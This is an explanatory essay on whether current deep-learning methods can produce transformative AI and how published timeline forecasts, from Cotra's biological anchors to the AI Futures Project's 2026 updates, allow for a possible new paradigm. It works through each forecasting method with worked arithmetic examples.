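# Will deep learning produce transformative AI, and how should timeline forecasts allow for a new paradigm?

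## What counts as a new paradigm, and what the forecasts predict

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival mostly extend trends in deep learning, specifically in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect deep learning to produce TAI with more computing power and ordinary improvements. Others think that a different basic way of building AI, a "new paradigm", has to come first, and some of them conclude that the forecasts are too early. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a paradigm and which event a forecast concerns, and people on both sides often leave one of these unstated.

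### How current systems work

Early AI researchers often wrote their programs' knowledge by hand. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives an example from the 1970s. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

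A neural network gets its knowledge from examples instead. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. To train the network, developers feed in an example and compare the output with the right answer to measure the error. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The process repeats with the next example.

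The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times the input. If the input is 3, the right answer is 12, and *w* starts at 2, the output is 6 and the squared error is 36. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, *w* rises by 0.36 to 2.36, the output becomes 7.08, and the squared error falls to about 24. Further rounds bring *w* close to 4, where the error is zero. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights but are trained by the same kind of procedure.

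Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model, whose first layers may detect edges and basic shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features as its weights are adjusted, without a programmer specifying them.

Most leading general-purpose systems use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Many earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, in order. A transformer relies on a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each word in a passage bears on each of the others and combines their information accordingly. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU,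 which measures similarity to human translations. It also trained much faster because chips could do more of the work in parallel, and that made very large models practical.

An LLM is usually a transformer that developers first train to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, so it is about 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Training the model to reduce this error over an immense body of text produces a "base model" with broad knowledge of language and of much that people have written down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

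Developers then train the base model further. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a reward or penalty, and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This run-time reasoning uses extra computation for each question. The same report compares two systems on a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. The reasoning system tried a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a file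 store or a computer interface, which turns them into agents that can carry out multi-step tasks.

"Current methods" means the combination of large pretrained transformers with further training by reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time, and tools. This combination has changed even recently, with gains over the year to early 2026 coming increasingly from the later stages of training and from run-time computation, and less from larger models alone. Critics emphasize one feature that has stayed much the same. As Transformer points out, the weights are frozen after training, so an LLM in use does not go on learning as a person does.

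### Four levels of paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, popularized the word "paradigm" for the shared achievements and standards that guide a scientific community until a revolution replaces them. In debates about AI, people use it far more loosely, for any basic way of building systems. This loose usage matters because AI methods nest inside one another, and much of what people call a new paradigm keeps most of the old one.

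| Level | What defines it | What a break at this level would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Connected units whose weights come from data | Systems that work by some other means, such as hand-written rules |
| Deep learning | Many layers, with weights adjusted step by step to reduce error | A different way of learning, or networks joined to something of another kind |
| Transformers and LLMs | The attention mechanism; training to predict text | A network of another design, or one that learns to predict something else |
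| The current training recipe | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and tools | Another way of training the same kind of model |

The order is useful even though the borders are not sharp. Transformers also process images and speech, so "transformer" and "LLM" overlap but do not mean the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay, treats the history of the field as an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor and all neural networks have a distant one. In this picture, the question is how far back the common ancestor of LLMs and artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies, where AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at or above human level.

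The claim that a new paradigm is needed can be true at one level and false at another. A critic might have argued at the start of 2024 that larger pretraining runs would not make LLMs good at hard mathematics and that something new was needed. Later that year, developers released models trained to reason at length before answering, and in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The critic would have been right about the training method, or at least nobody has shown that pretraining alone would have been enough. But if the critic meant that mathematics required something other than an LLM, the same results would be strong evidence against the claim.

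The other example is a future shift that may never happen. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long held that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, and he proposes a design that predicts abstract summaries of the world rather than words or pixels. If he is right, human-level AI requires a new paradigm at the level of LLMs but not at the level of deep learning. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, which would be a more fundamental change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) group both men as "paradigm shift advocates". They report that members of this group expect AGI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, a range wide enough to suggest that the group holds more than one view.

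Because the levels nest, probabilities about them have to respect an order. Whatever the current recipe can achieve, LLMs can achieve, and whatever LLMs can achieve, deep learning can achieve. So for any one target:

P(current recipe suffices) ≤ P(LLMs suffice) ≤ P(deep learning suffices)

A forecaster can consistently give, say, 30, 50 and 85 percent for the three meanings of "the current paradigm". Two people who quote 30 and 85 percent may therefore be using different meanings rather than disagreeing.

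### What the forecasts are about

The term transformative AI goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's rough definition was AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, a system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages, or if it were an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drove the transition.

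These definitions do not require a machine with all human abilities. An AI that sped up science enough could qualify even if it were poor at many other things, and Karnofsky meant TAI to be mostly the less restrictive term. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds them all somewhat ambiguous.

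AGI is defined by what a system can do and TAI by its effect on the world, and the two can arrive decades apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. They note that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity lagged its adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be much shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

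Forecasters also use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the "automated coder". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing the entire coding staff. In later versions, the milestone is reached when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In place of AGI, the group uses a demanding standard, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for the automated coder, not for AGI, at mid-2028, and Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. Since August 2026, the group has stated its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing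 it down.

The choice of target can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task was 2047. The median for the full automation of all human occupations was 2116, 69 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. Some of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than considered beliefs about deployment, which is another reason to be careful when comparing dates across definitions.

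A forecast's target and its level of paradigm also interact. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found two supposed limitations of current systems especially plausible: they may be unable to keep learning during use, and they need far more data than people do. Yet he thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of these systems could automate all or almost all of AI research despite both limitations, and that paradigm changes would follow soon after. On that view, current methods suffice for the automated coder but may well not suffice for AGI. A probability that current methods will suffice is therefore meaningless unless the forecast first specifies its target and level of paradigm.

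### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that AI timelines ignore the need for a new paradigm are usually making three claims. The insufficiency claim is that current methods, with ordinary improvements, will not reach the target. The delay claim is that finding and developing a replacement will take a long time. The neglect claim is that existing forecasts allow too little for either possibility, so their dates are too early or their ranges too narrow. The first two claims are about technology and research, but the neglect claim is about what certain forecasters did, so judging it requires examining their forecasts.

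Even if LLMs never become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. This is the main point of Astral Codex Ten's essay, which accepts the premise for the sake of argument and replies that the missing advance could come within a few years. LeCun is among the firmest believers that LLMs are insufficient, yet in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. There may be other reasons to expect a long wait.

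Current methods could also be insufficient without forecasters having neglected that possibility. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of AGI by 2035, and both put it at 80 percent if current methods suffice. The first publishes 80 percent. The second gives a 40 percent chance that current methods fall short and, in that case, a 15 percent chance that a replacement still reaches AGI by 2035. Her forecast is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54, or 54 percent. Only the first forecaster neglected the possibility that current methods fall short, and this is true whether or not they turn out to suffice.

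To support the neglect claim, a critic must show that a forecast gives insufficiency and delay less weight than the evidence supports. This can be hard to tell from published forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085. His model had put that date at 2062, and he moved it later to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. A tail that long leaves room for a slow change of paradigm, but given his reasons, it does not prove that he allowed for one specifically. In the same AI Futures Project publication, Kokotajlo gave a 6 percent chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, and he left open whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of its main trend.

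## Where timeline forecasts assume that current methods continue

Most published timeline calculations have two parts. The forecaster first estimates how much of some measurable quantity, usually computing power, AI needs to reach the target. The forecaster then projects how fast that quantity will grow, and the forecast date is the year in which the projection reaches the estimated amount. The assumption that current methods continue enters mostly in the first part. Estimating how much computing power AGI needs requires assuming some method that turns computing power into ability, and current methods have the best-measured record.

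### Biological anchors

Researchers were comparing computers with the brain long before deep learning succeeded. As the AI Futures Project recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three started from the number of operations a brain performs each second.

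In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, measures this in the number of arithmetic operations that training would take with 2020 algorithms. No transformative model existed to measure, so she took six reference points, or anchors, from biology and weighted each by the probability that it was roughly the right guide.

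| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples that last months or years | 15% |
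| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, learning from very long examples | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement well above the anchors | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience is needed to determine whether a network's performance has improved or worsened. Later forecasts use "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task a finished system can complete.

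The anchors are very far apart. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution was about 10^41, or 10^17 times as many.

She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how quickly hardware would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend on their largest training runs. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that in some future year a dollar buys 10^20 operations, the richest project spends $100 billion (10^11 dollars), and better algorithms make each operation as useful as 100 operations were in 2020. That project can afford 10^20 × 10^11 × 10^2 = 10^33 units of effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If training TAI requires no more than that, the project can afford to do it that year.

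To turn this into a probability, the forecaster estimates for each anchor how likely it is that the requirement is within reach, and then averages the answers by weight. With invented chances of 90, 70, 50, 20, 50 and 0 percent, in the order of the table, the sum is:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.415

That is about 42 percent. When Cotra did this for every year with her own projections, she got a median of about 2050.

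The three neural-network anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight, depend most on current methods. Each assumes that a network on the scale of the brain, trained by the methods of 2020 on enough data, would be transformative. The evolution anchor depends less on those methods, since a search as large as natural selection might produce a new way of learning. The algorithmic projection also leaves some room for new ideas. Past gains in efficiency came partly from inventions such as the transformer, so extending that trend assumes more inventions that bring gains of about the same size.

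The 10 percent for "none of these" allows for a new paradigm less than it appears to. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, it covers the possibility that all the anchors significantly underestimate the computation needed. It adds nothing to the sum above. If the anchors shared the full weight, the answer would be 0.415 ÷ 0.9, or 46 percent, so the allowance lowers the forecast for that year by about 5 points.

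The 10 percent arguably includes the case in which the methods of 2020 can never produce TAI, since their requirement would then be infinite. But it comes with no estimate of when someone would find a better method or how long developers would need to build it up. It also allows only for requirements higher than the anchors imply, although a new method that learned as efficiently as a child might need much less computation than most of them imply. The 10 percent may also be the wrong number. A forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance that these methods fall short would get 0.6 × 0.46, or about 28 percent for the same year, plus whatever chance she gives to a replacement arriving by then.

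### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Cotra set the rates of her trends in advance. Later models made those rates depend on AI itself. The best known are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE. According to the AI Futures Project, both use Cotra's method to set the training requirement for AGI. They add a period before AGI in which AI already does some of the work of improving software and hardware.

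The models divide this research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20 percent of them and automating them all. If AGI needed 10^33 units and the gap were a factor of 10,000, AI would be doing 20 percent of the tasks at 10^29, and its labour would speed up the rest of the climb. To convert research effort into better software, the models use what economists call semi-endogenous growth, in which progress depends on effort but gets harder as it accumulates. A simple version is:

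growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, R is research input, and the other letters are constants. If λ and β are both 1, doubling software efficiency doubles the research input needed to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. AI labour increases R, which improves software and so increases effective compute. With more effective compute, AI automates more tasks, which increases R again.

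With Davidson's original settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. On the AI Futures Project's account, Davidson's date moved because the inputs grew faster, so the update shouldn't persuade a forecaster who doubted in 2020 that a large enough network would produce AGI.

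The feedback loop also depends on the assumption that current methods continue. Each research task becomes automatic at some level of effective compute, which rules out tasks that current methods can never do. Suppose that such tasks made up 30 percent of AI research, so that full automation required a different method. Even if AI did the other 70 percent instantly and every human researcher moved to the remaining tasks, they would get through only about 3.3 times as much research as before (1 ÷ 0.3).

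### Extending a measured trend

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from the performance of actual systems and no longer needed the brain as a yardstick. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that they complete at a stated success rate. In its simplest form, the forecast assumes that this horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals:

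time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the horizon is now 8 hours and doubles every 4 months, and the target is 2,048 hours, about a working year. Reaching the target would take 8 doublings, or 32 months.

The formula does not include deep learning, and a trend can continue through a change of method if the replacement arrives in time. The forecaster assumes that there will be no long gap between methods. If current methods stopped yielding progress after 5 doublings, a replacement took six years to find and develop, and the old pace then resumed, the target would be 20 + 72 + 12 = 104 months away instead of 32.

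The target horizon is also uncertain, because METR's tasks are only a proxy for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data on internal use to argue that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. If he is right, current methods could still suffice, but the trend would have to reach a longer horizon.

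Other forecasters extrapolate revenue instead of capabilities. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, on the scale of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that this was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do everything. That reason applies to AI in general, not specifically to the current methods behind the products that generate today's revenue.

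### How the AI Futures Model sets its requirement

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines a measured trend with a feedback loop like Davidson's. It starts with a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need, then extends the relation between time horizon and effective compute to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his guess for the required horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the time horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

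Using effective compute makes it possible to calculate what happens if growth in the inputs slows. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the time horizon doubles every 4 months, so that each doubling takes about 2.15 times as much effective compute. If shortages of chips, money or energy cut growth to about 3.2-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes 8 months. METR's simple fit, which runs in calendar time, leaves out both this slowdown and the opposite effect, in which AI speeds up its own development. The forecast uses many simulations with different parameter values to cover a range of such outcomes, and in most of them software contributes the majority of the progress toward AGI.

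The relation between time horizon and effective compute may bend too. The forecasters favour a superexponential curve, on which each doubling is easier than the last, because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length. In the example with 8 doublings, if effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 4 months, all 8 take about 23 months when each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and about 46 months when each takes 10 percent more. On the faster curve, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months.

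Users who expect diminishing returns from current methods can choose an exponential or even slower curve instead. They can less easily represent progress that flattens for years until an invention restarts it at a different rate, which is the kind of jump Kokotajlo considered adding.

The AI Futures Project leaves the question of whether current methods suffice to subjective judgment instead of calculating an answer. It places the question under a separate forecasting method, "intuition informed by arguments", which considers whether the current paradigm can scale to AGI or lacks something such as common sense, original thinking or the ability to keep learning. It calls such questions very important but says there are far too many to survey. It thinks any serious forecaster must weigh these arguments, and its own final forecasts, which include adjustments made outside the model, rest partly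 on doing so. But it also thinks trend extrapolation has probably predicted better than intuition alone. Its model therefore gives a date that assumes the trend continues, and each forecaster decides separately how much to trust that assumption.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state a similar assumption openly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted", they see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human level. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large sudden jumps in general ability. These are reasonable working assumptions for a safety plan, which has to be ready if powerful AI arrives by 2030, a date the researchers consider plausible. A forecaster also has to estimate the probability that the assumptions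 are true.

### Coding uplift and the ceiling on automation

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed how the AI Futures Model sets its requirement for an automated coder. By August 2026 they saw large weaknesses in time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They therefore added two more measures: the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They give coding uplift the most weight.

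The forecast extrapolates "uplift minus 1" because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speedup. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the calculation gives May 2028 for an automated coder.

Current uplift is much less certain than that date suggests. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, but the authors suspect that employees overestimate. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, the automated coder is 33 months away with a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months away with a starting uplift of 4.

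In the full model, the assumption that current methods suffice comes down largely to one parameter. The AI Futures Project represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve, which in simple form is:

share = A ÷ (1 + e^−(x − m))

Here x rises with the logarithm of effective compute, m is the midpoint of the curve, and A is the level the curve approaches. The authors set A above 1 because they consider it unrealistic that people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, as an A of exactly 1 would imply. If A is 1.1, the share reaches 100 percent when x is about 2.3 units past the midpoint. If A were 0.95, the share would never reach 100 percent, however much effective compute developers had.

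Most critics would agree that some kind of AI will eventually do all these tasks. They dispute whether current methods will be able to do them all with more effective compute, as forecasters now measure it. Someone who thinks LLMs will always fail at an essential 5 percent of coding work can accept every growth rate in the model and still reject the date it predicts.

The authors also assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and they acknowledge that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

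Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave quite similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement reduces the worry that a flaw in one measure drives the result. It is much weaker evidence about whether current methods suffice, because a lasting limit could eventually hold back all three measures, and each date depends on the same projection of effective compute. Sarma and colleagues similarly think the field's shift toward earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, but they warn that all these methods share significant limitations. They want independent researchers to test the core assumptions of influential models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

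### The forecasts of 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, mainly because measured time horizons were growing faster than the two forecasters had expected. The August update moved their medians earlier again and added Halstead's forecast.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
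|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are just over two years apart, but the late ends of the ranges are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance that the automated coder arrives after April 2030, while Lifland gives the same chance to dates after October 2070. Kokotajlo's forecast, unlike Lifland's, leaves hardly any room for a decades-long search for a new paradigm.

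*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives much earlier dates, this time for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions, the AI blogger Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. Zvi puts the chance of one in 2027 a little below 50 percent.

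The main reason for the change was a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The update translates this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given a less than 4 percent chance of happening by November. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration can continue.

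To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and selected the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. These gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also looked for reasons the model had missed the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion. Selecting simulations this way is a sensible use of new evidence, but it is limited to futures the model already contains. If none of the simulations includes a task that current methods can never do, none of the selected ones will either, however well they match the observed speedup.

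### Where a new paradigm would enter each forecast

Some forecasts don't assume that current methods will continue. Davidson's "semi-informative priors", for example, starts from the success rates of comparable research efforts. In forecasts that extend trends, a new paradigm could make the date earlier or later.

| Method | What the forecaster extrapolates | Where a new paradigm would enter | Which way it would push the date |
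|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and spending | The training requirement, including the 10 percent outside the anchors | Later if current methods need more than the anchors imply; earlier if a new method needs less |
| Davidson's model and GATE | The same quantities, with AI speeding up research | The training requirement and the share of research tasks that AI can do | Later if some tasks resist automation; earlier if AI helps to find a better method |
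| METR's simple fit | Time horizon against calendar time | The slope of the trend | Later if progress stalls before a replacement is ready; earlier if the replacement makes the trend steeper |
| Revenue | Sales of AI companies | The range of work that AI products can do | Later if sales level off; earlier if a new method opens up more work |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue against effective compute | The shape of the curves and the ceiling on automated coding tasks | Later if the ceiling is below 100 percent; earlier if a new method gets more from the same computing power |

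## Whether forecasts built on current methods are overconfident

Critics who call these forecasts overconfident may mean either of two things. A forecaster's range may be too narrow, so that the true date falls outside her 80 percent ranges much more than a fifth of the time. Or her median may be wrong in one direction, in which case a wider range hides the mistake without correcting it. The argument from paradigms usually makes both charges at once:

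1. Earlier forecasters who reasoned from the leading methods of their day expected human-level AI far too soon.
2. Current forecasters reason from deep learning in the same way.
3. Their dates hold only if deep learning suffices, yet they or their readers treat the dates as unconditional.
4. Deep learning may well not suffice, and a replacement could take a long time.
5. So the forecasts give too much probability to early dates and too little to late ones.

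The claims about forecasters are weaker than they first appear.

### Forecasts from inside earlier methods

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Both men worked in symbolic AI, which used hand-written rules. Symbolic programs had already proved theorems and solved puzzles, but vision, language and common sense turned out to be much harder.

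Japan's Fifth Generation project repeated the pattern on a national scale. In 1982 the government began a ten-year programme to build computers that would draw logical inferences in parallel, aiming eventually for machines that could converse and translate. The engineers built parallel inference machines, but the project fell short of its most ambitious goals, and the field later turned to other approaches.

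These cases support the historical premise less directly than critics suggest. Simon and Minsky generalised from a few striking programs rather than extending a measured trend, so their failed predictions are evidence against expert intuition at least as much as against extrapolation. The Fifth Generation project was a bet on a technology, and its planners did not forecast a date for AGI.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the shared mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. It is the assumption that early success at a task puts one on a continuous path to the final goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the Moon. The comparison works because everyone already knows that climbing trees cannot get anyone to the Moon. But Robert Goddard's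 first liquid-fuel rocket, in 1926, rose only about 12 metres, lower than many trees, and rockets later reached the Moon. An observer could not have worked out from height alone which method would get there, and would have needed to know how each one worked. Similarly, a critic who thinks that LLMs cannot lead to transformative AI needs to know how they work, not just how far they have come.

### Predictions that stay the same distance away

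In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years in the future. The writer Charles Platt had earlier proposed a similar rule, that AI is always thirty years off. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used Platt's rule to criticize Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which gave a median of about 2050, thirty years away. He suggested that forecasters drift towards whatever number sounds reasonable.

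The database's 95 predictions are a small sample. If a third of them fell in some range, the usual margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points either way, even if the forecasters had worked independently. Forecasters read one another, so the effective sample is smaller. If the predictions were spread evenly over the field's first six decades, there would be about 16 per decade, too few to compare one school of AI with another.

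One of the paper's best-known findings, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, has also been discredited. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her.

Even a real cluster would not prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. Suppose AI has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, if it has not yet arrived. The median is then always 20 years away, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would repeat that number every year until AI arrived. The repetition is suspicious only if the forecast stays the same after something that should change it, such as a large advance in the technology. The forecasts of 2026 also no longer fit the pattern. In August, the AI Futures Project's medians for the automated coder were between one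 and four years away.

### When a conditional date becomes an unconditional one

Cotra modelled when developers could afford to train a transformative system using roughly the methods of 2020. She stated that this was not a direct estimate of when such a system would arrive, but that qualification is easily lost. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her findings simply as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra is partly responsible for this reading, because after weighing reasons why the numbers might be too early or too late, she accepted them as a rough central estimate for transformative AI.

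A forecaster who takes this step overlooks two possibilities. Current methods may fail, which would make the true date later, or somebody may find a better method before current ones produce transformative AI, which would make it earlier.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2035, on the assumption that current methods suffice. If the chance that they do is 70 percent, the chance of reaching AGI through them by 2035 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. Give a new paradigm a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI by the same year, independently of how current methods fare. The chance that at least one of them gets there is:

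1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.48

The two omissions almost cancel out, so the published 50 percent was about right. The total would be 38 percent if the new paradigm had a 5 percent chance, and 58 percent if it had a 35 percent chance. If the same unsolved problem is likely to delay both routes, the total is lower than the formula gives. Critics are therefore right that a conditional date needs correcting, but they need an estimate of how soon a new method might arrive to know whether to move the date earlier or later.

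### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on biological anchors

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known attack on a forecast of this kind, but it does not conclude that the date was too early. The essay is an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so he invented his opponents' replies. His central claim is that the arrival of AGI depends on three quantities: the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the number of operations a brain performs is just as uninformative, because an AI's use of computation will differ from a brain's as much as its use of energy does.

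Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky answered that new knowledge does not reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. He calculated that at Cotra's rate, programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 system. He thought this absurd because deeper neural networks did not work in 2006. The leading entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Its builders had no known way to use that much computation to make a single better model.

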